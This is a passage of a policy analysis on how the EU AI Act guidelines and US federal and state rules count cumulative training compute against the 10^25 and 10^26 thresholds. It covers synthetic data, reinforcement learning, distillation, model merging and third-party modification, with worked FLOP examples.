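Erben and colleagues give several reasons for not counting the compute used to generate data. Generated data keeps its value after training and can be stored or used for other models, so making it is more like compiling a dataset than training. A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model wrote it. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on human preferences, came from 17 models, many of them closed, whose compute use is undisclosed. Finally, Erben and colleagues don't want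 to treat companies that generate their own data differently from those that buy it.

Another of their objections concerns rejected samples. One developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so the compute behind a single training example varies widely. This is a problem for a buyer who sees only the finished dataset. A provider that generated the data has much less difficulty, because it needs only the generator's size and the total number of tokens the generator processed.

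The best argument for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is that such data can greatly improve a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning added only about 2% to the original training compute. Leaving out generation would also create a loophole. A provider could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to produce excellent data, train a model on it with 5 × 10^24, and report only the second figure. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to find designs that comply with its wording but not its purpose.

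The wording of the law also supports the Commission's position. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total, and Erben and colleagues concede that it should therefore count. A provider that still followed their recommendation would be relying on a definition the regulator has rejected.

The table applies both approaches to the same provider, with some further work that it might plausibly have done.

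| Work | FLOP | In the European Commission's total? | In Erben and colleagues' total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 13.3 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Filtering 100 trillion tokens of web text with an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^24 | Unclear | No |
| Exploratory training runs | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
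| Evaluations on 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Training a reward model on a million pairs of answers | 1.2 × 10^21 | No | No |
| Training the 400-billion-parameter generator on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **1.04 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^25 with filtering** | **8 × 10^24** |

It is unclear whether filtering counts, because the web text is not synthetic and the Commission doesn't mention data selection in either of its lists. The general rule seems to include filtering, since choosing better text improves a model, but Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing. If the provider had used no synthetic data, filtering would bring its total to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a filter with 11 billion parameters would take the total past the threshold.

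Neither total includes the largest item, the compute used to train the generator, which is at least three times everything the Commission counts. Including it would give a fuller picture of where the new model's capabilities came from. But it would also put almost any model that learned from a frontier model's output above 10^25 FLOP, however small the model was. The Commission compromises between that result and the exclusion that Erben and colleagues prefer by counting the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the generator.

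## Computation added after pre-training: reinforcement learning, distillation, merging and modification

Pre-training used to account for nearly all of a language model's training compute, so a good estimate of that run was enough to estimate the total. But some developers now use more compute to adapt a finished model than its original developer used to pre-train it. This later work is harder to measure, and a different company may have done it.

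### The growing share of post-training

Erben and colleagues arrived at their figure of about 1% for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B by a rough calculation. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, an example of 1,000 tokens takes 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP. Meta ran about 9,000 training steps, and Erben and colleagues assumed 16,000 examples per step, a number they took from the size of Meta's pre-training batches:

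2.43 × 10^15 × 9,000 × 16,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Fine-tuning batches may well have been smaller, in which case the true share of compute is below 1%. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 20% of its total compute, equal to a quarter of its pre-training compute. If a provider pre-trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training in the same proportion as Llama's would bring the total to 8.6 × 10^24. R1's proportion would bring it to 1.06 × 10^25, above the European threshold.

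The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pre-trained models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also attribute recent capability gains to more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on this scaling thin and suggests that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

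The clearest public figures come from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool now called Grok Build. Cursor takes models that other companies have released and trains them further. According to Digital Applied, a secondary source, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used more compute after pre-training than the base model's developer had used to pre-train it. Cursor's Lee Robinson said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page gives the company's own share of the compute as 85%.

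| Model | Share of compute added to the base model | Base-model compute at which the total reaches 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning only | about 1% | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | 8 × 10^24 |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 50% | below 5 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 | about 75% | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Cursor gets its base models from others and specialises in coding, so it has good reason to put its compute into later training. Its compute shares also combine reinforcement learning with continued pre-training, mostly on code. They show how much compute can be added after pre-training, but they aren't typical of companies that pre-train their own models.

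It is possible to turn Cursor's shares into a rough number of operations. The base of both newer models is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 32 billion active parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* page lists about 15 trillion training tokens, on top of an earlier model called Kimi-K2-Base:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

*Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, on besthub.dev, reports that Cursor's chart gives the older model and this second stage 7.5% each. The base as a whole therefore took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. If that is 25% of Composer 2's compute and 15% of Composer 2.5's, the two models took 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, both well above the threshold. But Cursor may be measuring "compute" in operations, chip-hours or money, and in reinforcement learning the shares can differ a lot depending on which it used.

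### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model must generate answers before it can be trained on them. Generation needs only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training takes the usual 6. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and the formula 6 × P × D omits a quarter of it. If the developer trains only on the best of every eight answers, each token kept takes 16 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so the formula counts only 27% of the compute.

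The Commission would count the compute used to generate the answers because they are synthetic data that isn't public. Erben and colleagues would also count it, because the answers depend on the current state of the model that is learning from them.

The number of tokens can be hard to define when the model is an agent that uses tools, because it has to process files, search results and error messages as well as its own text. Software normally stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the chip processes each token once. Without these stored results, an agent that takes 100 steps and gradually fills a context of 100,000 tokens would process about 5 million tokens, 50 times as many. Cursor's agents work through sequences of hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. At that length, attention can require as much computation as everything the simple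 formula includes.

Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they spend more of their time fetching data from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though its appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

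The difference between those ranges could change how a model is classified. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, then runs reinforcement learning for 2 million H100-hours, which has a theoretical maximum of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At 5% to 20% utilisation, the total is between 9.4 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold. At 1% to 10%, the total stays below 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It reaches the threshold at about 14% utilisation.

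It is also a mistake to apply the pre-training utilisation rate to the whole run. When a developer trains on everything the model writes, generation takes 2 FLOP for every 6 FLOP of training. If generation runs at 5% utilisation and training at 25%, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 62.5% of the chip-hours. Applying 25% utilisation to all the chip-hours then gives twice the real compute.

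The same effect could lower Cursor's figures. If its shares refer to chip-hours, and its own training ran at 10% utilisation while the base model's ran at 25%, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 1.9 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Both estimates are still above the threshold, but Composer 2 is close enough to it that other errors could matter.

Developers often generate answers on different chips from those they use for training, sometimes in another company's data centre. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job that spanned three regions. Fireworks AI generated the answers on clusters in the United States and Europe, which downloaded the updated model after every training step. A hardware-based estimate would need records from both companies. Erben and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, since a provider can log only the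 hardware it controls.

Counting tokens may be easier, because the training software receives every finished answer and can record its length. But that count will miss unfinished answers. Cursor's answer-generating service sometimes went down during the run while training continued, and any answers lost partway through used compute without reaching the trainer.

In Composer 2's expert layers, the forward pass used 4-bit numbers, to match the chips that generated the answers, and the backward pass used 8-bit numbers. If a chip is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, its effective peak for this mixture is only 1.2 times the 8-bit peak, because the backward pass accounts for two thirds of the operations. Chips that only generate answers have a higher effective peak, so a provider using the hardware-based method should estimate the training chips and the answer-generating chips separately.

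Some chips do several jobs in turn. During the Composer 2 run, Cursor moved GPUs over to test the model at selected training steps. The Commission lets providers leave testing out of their compute estimates, but to do so Cursor would need to know how many hours the GPUs spent on each job.

Serving customers is harder to separate from training, because the same operations can serve them and produce training data. On its Composer page, Cursor describes running versions of the model for real users, using their interactions as the reward signal, and releasing an improved version several times a day. Cursor would have run those forward passes for its customers anyway, but they also contribute to the model's capabilities.

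Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters processes a trillion tokens of customer traffic a day, and its provider selects the most useful 1% for training. Over 150 days, generating and training on that 1% takes about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Processing all the traffic takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to reach the threshold on its own. Read strictly, the Commission's rule on discarded samples would count all of it, because the provider had to process all the traffic to find the most useful 1%. A more sensible reading would count only the traffic that became training data, since the rest exists to serve customers.

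### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute that trained the teacher, which it calls the parent model. The student's own training counts, but the Commission doesn't say whether to count the forward passes the teacher runs to produce its outputs. Its general rule suggests that they count, because the student learns from those outputs. Erben and colleagues also conclude that when a teacher is no longer training, its inference counts but its training doesn't.

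In distillation, the teacher's forward passes can easily use more compute than training the student. For each token, the teacher uses 2 FLOP per active parameter and the student uses 6, so the teacher uses more compute whenever it has over three times as many active parameters. If a student with 50 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens with a teacher that has 400 billion active parameters, the student uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher uses 8 × 10^24.

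| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher on the same tokens | 8 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **1.1 × 10^25** |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens, not counted | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Most of the student's training compute therefore comes from a model that isn't in the product, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies only if that compute is counted.

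Distillation doesn't fit easily into the framework of Erben and colleagues, who list it among the problems that still need work. They count the compute used to generate a teacher's "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, but not the compute used to generate its written text, which they treat as reusable synthetic data. Yet soft labels for a fixed set of documents don't depend on the student either, so another developer could in principle reuse them. The full labels are too big to keep in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the labels for 10 trillion tokens would take up about 2.6 exabytes. But developers can make the labels small enough to reuse by storing probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position.

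A provider that uses a competitor's model as the teacher can't measure the teacher's compute. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude model for distillation. MiniMax would not know the size of the model that wrote them. The uncertainty probably doesn't matter in this case, because generating all the exchanges would have taken only about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP if each involved 10,000 tokens and the teacher had a trillion active parameters.

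The Commission's exclusion covers the parent's training "whether or not" the parent is the same as the model in question. Cursor, for example, used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher. It took points where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and inserted a short hint into the text. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities the model gave with the hint. Taken literally, the exclusion would let Cursor leave out all the compute that had trained Composer 2.5 up to that point, because it trained the "parent". That can't be the intention, because the Commission also requires providers to include all compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A more reasonable reading is that self-distillation adds only the extra forward passes and training steps.

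### Merged and initialised weights

Developers can also build a model by reusing the parameters, or weights, of existing ones. For example, they can average the weights of several models or start a training run from another model's weights instead of random numbers. The Commission requires providers to count the compute used to train any weights they combine or start from.

This produces an odd difference from distillation. Suppose a provider has a large model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and wants a small one. If it trains a new model from random weights to imitate the large one, the 5 × 10^25 doesn't count. If it instead deletes most of the large model's parameters and retrains the rest, all 5 × 10^25 counts because the small model starts from existing weights. The two small models could have the same size and similar abilities, but only the second would be certain to exceed the threshold.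 Developers often combine the two methods, as Meta did for its smallest Llama 3.2 models, and the rule on existing weights then applies.

The Commission doesn't explain what to do when the merged models share a common base. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each on a different subject with another 10^24, and averages the results. Adding the three copies' totals of 7 × 10^24 each gives 2.1 × 10^25, but this counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which gives 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. This is almost certainly also the right reading of the Commission's rule, because the provider performed the base's operations only once.

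They treat averaging within a single training run the same way. Developers often save copies of a model during training and average the last few. The compute used to produce each copy includes the compute used for the earlier ones, so the total is just the compute of the run.

Counting compute is more contentious when the merged models have no common base. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest single figure, 10^25, rather than the sum, 10^26, because the combination draws on abilities the ten models already have and may not create new ones. The AI Act's presumption applies only to models above 10^25, so the combined model would fall just outside it. If the provider then spent another 5 × 10^23 on training the parts to work together, the total would be 1.05 ×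 10^25 and the presumption would apply. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26 before any such training, so the presumption already applies.

| What the developer does with the ten models | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them separate and sends each question to the best one | Not covered | 10^25 for each model |
| Uses them as experts in one model | 10^26 | 10^25 |
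| Averages them into one set of weights | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Erben and colleagues admit that counting only the largest model's figure would let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the threshold, even though training them took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. It is also unclear why averaging the models should make the total ten times higher than using them as experts. Erben and colleagues note that merging brings diminishing returns, so the sum probably overstates the capabilities of an averaged model as well. They would also add up the compute of separate text and image models that a developer fuses before release.

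The Commission's rule is easier to apply and harder to avoid, but it can overstate a model's compute. A provider that builds a small, weak component from a very large model's weights must count the large model's entire compute total. The provider can still contest the classification by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced.

### One model over its whole lifecycle

The rules above apply to a single model, but developers often release new versions. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, as the same model.

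Later training can therefore take a released model over the threshold. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning over the following year. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify the Commission, which it did not have to do at release. This is why the Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute after a model is on the market.

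The recital on cumulative compute covers only activities "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude training after release. That training could still count if each update is treated as a separate deployment, since it takes place before the updated version is deployed. This approach works less well for a model like Composer, which changes several times a day and has no obvious point at which to calculate the total.

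The broad definition also makes it unclear how to count compute for parallel versions of a model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a coding version and a medical version with another 2 × 10^24 each. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the Commission's definition treats them as one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the general rule, the medical training would seem not to count toward the coding version, because it contributed nothing to that version's capabilities. The Commission doesn't resolve this conflict, and a provider with many specialised versions could reach very different totals depending on which reading it used.

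The compute count restarts when a provider pre-trains a new model from scratch. A provider that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year to a 7 × 10^24 FLOP base model passes the threshold with the second update. A provider that instead pre-trains a new 7 × 10^24 FLOP model every year never passes it, despite using far more compute overall. The rule makes sense if capabilities accumulate in the weights, but it gives providers near the threshold a reason to discard a base model they could have kept using.

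### When another company modifies the model

The lifecycle rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. Under the Commission's indicative test, an unconnected company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would make it easier to modify a small model than a large one without becoming a provider. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider can't foresee when assessing systemic risks.

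The one-third threshold is fairly high. If another company had done R1's post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have added only about a quarter to the training compute and stayed below the threshold, despite the large gain in reasoning. A separate Joint Research Centre study proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would address this weakness but require a lot of testing.

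In July 2025, the Commission thought few modifications would meet its test, which it described as mainly forward-looking. Composer 2, released in March 2026, meets it by a wide margin. Three quarters of the compute came from Cursor, so the modification used three times as much as the original model. Even if the shares refer to chip-hours, the ratio is still about 1.2 under the utilisation figures assumed above.

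**When the original figure is unknown.** A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute its developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

These fallback figures are usually much stricter. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the normal limit for modifying it is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 60 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have a strong incentive to find a token count and make at least a rough estimate of the base model's compute.

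An error in that estimate can change the result of the test. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a modifier adds 9 × 10^24, or 30%. If the modifier underestimates the original by 30%, at 2.1 × 10^25, the calculated limit falls from 10^25 to 7 × 10^24 and the modifier wrongly concludes that it has become a provider. Errors cancel when both figures are wrong by the same factor, for example because the same assumed utilisation is too high for both, but not when the original compute is mostly pre-training and the modification is mostly reinforcement learning, which runs at a lower utilisation.

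For models without systemic risk, the one-third test uses the Commission's narrower count of training compute, which may leave out generating answers for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company takes a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, training only on the best of every eight answers. The whole modification uses 73% as much compute as the original training, but the training passes alone use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20%. The company is therefore a provider only if the count includes generating the answers.

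**Modifications below one third.** A modification can also take a model past 10^25 FLOP without making anyone responsible for the larger total. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the modification is only 31% of the original compute, so the company is not a provider under the one-third test, and the original provider's model remains at 8 × 10^24. The presumption would have applied if the original provider had done the same training itself. This gap affects only base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can still close it by designation.

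The guidelines don't specify whether the Commission would add up the compute from repeated modifications or judge each modification separately. A company that adds 10% of the original compute every month would pass the one-third threshold in the fourth month if the Commission uses the combined total, but would never pass it otherwise.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and it can be unclear who counts as the modifier because the customer supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission would decide case by case and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, each customer's fine-tuning becomes part of the lifecycle of the provider's model. If the Commission then counted all versions together, a thousand customers using 10^21 FLOP each would add 10^24 FLOP to the provider's total,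 although each version would include only 10^21 FLOP of that fine-tuning.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has lighter duties than one that trained a model from scratch. It has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Cursor's position would be different because its base model's estimated training compute is below 10^25 FLOP and only the combined total is above it. The Commission's section on modifiers doesn't discuss that case, but its rule on existing weights covers it and would make Cursor responsible for the whole total, including Moonshot's share, if Composer counts as a general-purpose model. Cursor might argue that a coding specialist doesn't count, but the Commission treats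 code as a form of text.

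## How rules outside the European Union define the total

US federal and state rules have mostly used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, since 2023, but they differ on what counts towards it. The executive order that introduced the figure left the details to the Commerce Department. California's law adds a sentence about later training, and New York's now follows it. The most detailed counting instructions are in an export rule that the government never enforced.

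### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions. The order's reporting section doesn't mention fine-tuning, synthetic data or abandoned runs, and it sets no error margin.

The US order's unit was broader than the AI Act's, which covers only operations involving floating-point numbers. A provider that trains a one-bit model partly with integer arithmetic could argue for leaving those steps out of its European total, but the US order clearly included them. Read literally, "integer operations" would also include the arithmetic a chip does to track memory addresses. Standard estimates leave this arithmetic out, and the drafters probably didn't intend to include it.

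The order also left open whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two, a choice that can halve the reported total.

For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order didn't explain how to measure "primarily". Suppose a company takes a language model trained with 10^25 operations and trains it on DNA with another 10^24. The new training uses only biological data and is ten times the lower threshold, but it makes up 9% of the model's total compute. If "primarily" refers to the whole model, only the 10^26 threshold applies, and the model is far below it.

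Companies had to report planned training as well as training under way, so they needed a forecast of the total. They also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. That maximum is easier to calculate than training compute because it doesn't depend on utilisation, but it still depends on the number format. A cluster reaches 10^20 operations per second with about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, or half as many at their 8-bit peak.

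### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which the Bureau describes as the industry convention.

The order used the total for a model, whereas the proposal covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Reinforcement learning is therefore training, but it may not be part of the same run as pre-training. If a company used 9.7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, but neither stage would reach the threshold if they counted as separate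 runs.

Generating synthetic data probably falls outside the definition, because the new model learns nothing while another model is writing text for it.

Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter of runs they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The proposal gave companies 14 days to fill in missing information in a notification, but it had no error margin and no specific procedure for incorrect forecasts. A company that expected to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations would have had no duty to notify, even though a small overrun could take it past the threshold. The Bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

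The Bureau had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Two months later, President Trump revoked the order that the rule was based on.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The weight control covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published the weights. The total therefore mattered when a developer wanted to send the weights abroad, and by then it could measure the compute instead of forecasting it.

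The Framework took effect in January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the Framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

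Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the Bureau has since formally repealed the Framework. The repeal appears to be part of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes that rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for chips, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies in five countries, which Gayed also mentions. The control on model weights presumably ended with the rest of the Framework.

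The Framework's notes on counting are still useful because they cover questions that the other US texts leave open. They define the total as the mathematical operations used for pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning. They exclude the "collection and curation" of training data, so a developer could leave out the compute used to filter web text with a model. The European Commission's guidelines don't settle whether that compute counts.

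The Bureau illustrated the count with a single-layer model with N parameters and arrived at the usual 6ND FLOP for D training examples. This overstates the compute for this example, because a single-layer model has no earlier layer to pass an error signal back to. The strict figure is 4ND, though the difference is negligible for a model with a hundred layers.

Developers were to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The phrase suggests a count based on the model's design, which would exclude steps repeated after a crash and recomputed activations. It would also favour counting only the half of the attention calculation that a language model needs, even if the software calculates all of it. The notes do not mention estimates based on chip-hours.

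### Synthetic data under the Framework

Under the Framework, developers had to count the compute used to generate synthetic data only if more than 10% of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generating model. In that case, if the generator's weights were also unpublished, developers had to add all the compute used to train it. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data at any share but never the compute used to train the generator.

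Suppose a company trains a small model with 10^24 operations, and a fifth of them involve private text written by a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total would exceed 1.2 × 10^26, and the company would need a licence to export the small model's weights. If the larger model's weights were public, or if only 9% of the operations involved its text, the small model would be far below the threshold.

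A company that bought its data could therefore need to know how much compute another developer had used. The supplier might refuse to disclose it, but a rough estimate would often be enough near the threshold. If training the generator alone took more than 10^26 operations, the total for any model that had to count them would also exceed 10^26.

If several models produced the training data for more than 10% of the operations, the developer was to count the training of only the largest of them. The notes don't specify whether each model had to pass 10% alone or whether their shares were added together. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and two private generators each supply the data for 6% of those operations. The generators took 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to train. If each must pass 10% alone, the total is 6 × 10^25. If the shares are added together, the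 company also counts the larger generator's training, and the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26.

A further note prevented double counting. If model A generated data to train models B and C, and both generated data for model D, the developer would count A's training only once. Erben and colleagues likewise count the training of a shared base only once when models are merged.

These notes give conflicting guidance on reinforcement learning. The answers a model writes during reinforcement learning are part of "all steps" of later training, which the developer had to count. But they are also unpublished data from a single model, which the developer could ignore below 10%. Suppose a company uses 9.7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, training on the best of every eight answers. Generating the answers takes about 3.6 × 10^24 of the reinforcement learning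 operations. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 if the company counts them and 9.8 × 10^25 if it doesn't. The reference to "all steps" probably favours counting them.

### Models built on published weights

The Framework did not control published models, and a company that trained one further needed a licence only if this additional training exceeded a fixed amount or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The fixed amount is 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the binding note but 2 × 10^25 in the Bureau's introduction to the rule.

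The difference could determine whether a company needs a licence. Suppose the most advanced published model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and a company adds 2.4 × 10^25 of its own, for a total of 1.04 × 10^26. The added compute is more than a quarter of the original, which is 2 × 10^25, so the company needs a licence under the introduction's figure but not under the note's. The note would presumably have prevailed.

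The Framework also exempted closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model. The threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would be exempt.

This second figure is much harder to estimate than a model's own training compute because it depends on benchmark scores and on how much compute an efficient developer would need, which training logs don't record. The Bureau expected companies to rely on official guidance or request a classification, and it specified that later improvements in training methods should not lower the figure.

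### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the executive order's unit, integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick, its total includes the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. Since the law refers to computing *for* reinforcement learning, the total should include the computing used to generate the model's answers as well as to train on them.

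In California, the total seems to include all the compute used to train a model, whoever did the training. If a company adds 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model that took 8 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California has no equivalent of the Framework's allowance for published weights or the one-third test in the European guidelines.

The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. The word "includes" may mean that the listed items are only examples, in which case the compute used to generate synthetic data could also count. But the order's basic phrase, "trained using", more naturally describes work on the model itself. The definition as Orrick gives it has no estimation method or error margin. It limits the law to general-purpose models trained on a broad data set, so a model trained only on DNA would be outside it even above 10^26 operations.

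New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A practical advantage of a cost test is that a developer can read its spending from its bills without knowing its utilisation.

Under a cost test, the price of computing could decide whether the law applied. At 30% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 94 million H100-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the run costs $187 million and meets the test. At $1 an hour, it costs $94 million and does not. Lower utilisation raises the cost, so an inefficient developer would be more likely to meet the test than an efficient one training the same model.

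New York's legislature removed the cost test from the RAISE Act before the law took effect. MultiState reports that the final version follows California's law in defining which models it covers. The amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The amendment probably changed the treatment of later training too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before the amendment, listed a threshold of 10^26 operations for both New York and California but noted only for California that the figure included fine-tuning. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the state may be able to clarify the remaining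 questions without new legislation.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Another of its models uses 8 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for the pre-training. The total is 1.03 × 10^26 operations, or 9.5 × 10^25 without the synthetic data.

| Rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
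| Executive Order 14110 | 9.5 × 10^25, or 1.03 × 10^26 with data generation | Unclear |
| 2024 proposed rule | 9 × 10^25 for the largest run, or 9.5 × 10^25 for both | Probably not |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 9.5 × 10^25, or at least 1.03 × 10^26 if the 10% rule applies | Depends on the data |
| California, and New York as amended | 9.5 × 10^25, or 1.03 × 10^26 with data generation | Probably not |

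The European presumption would apply under any of these counts, since pre-training alone uses nine times its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's method matters here only because it would also put the model's total above the US threshold.

The Framework's result depends on how much text the generator wrote. If the generator is the same size as the new model and the developer keeps all the text, training on it takes three times as much compute as generating it, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is 25% of the training total, so the compute used to generate the text also counts, which takes the model's total past 10^26. If the generator's weights are private, the compute used to train it counts as well.

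A generator with four times as many active parameters would produce a quarter as much text for the same compute. Training on that text would take 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the total, and the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it. The same exemption would apply to any generator more than about 2.5 times the size of the new model. A larger generator therefore made the rule easier to avoid, and it would probably produce better data.

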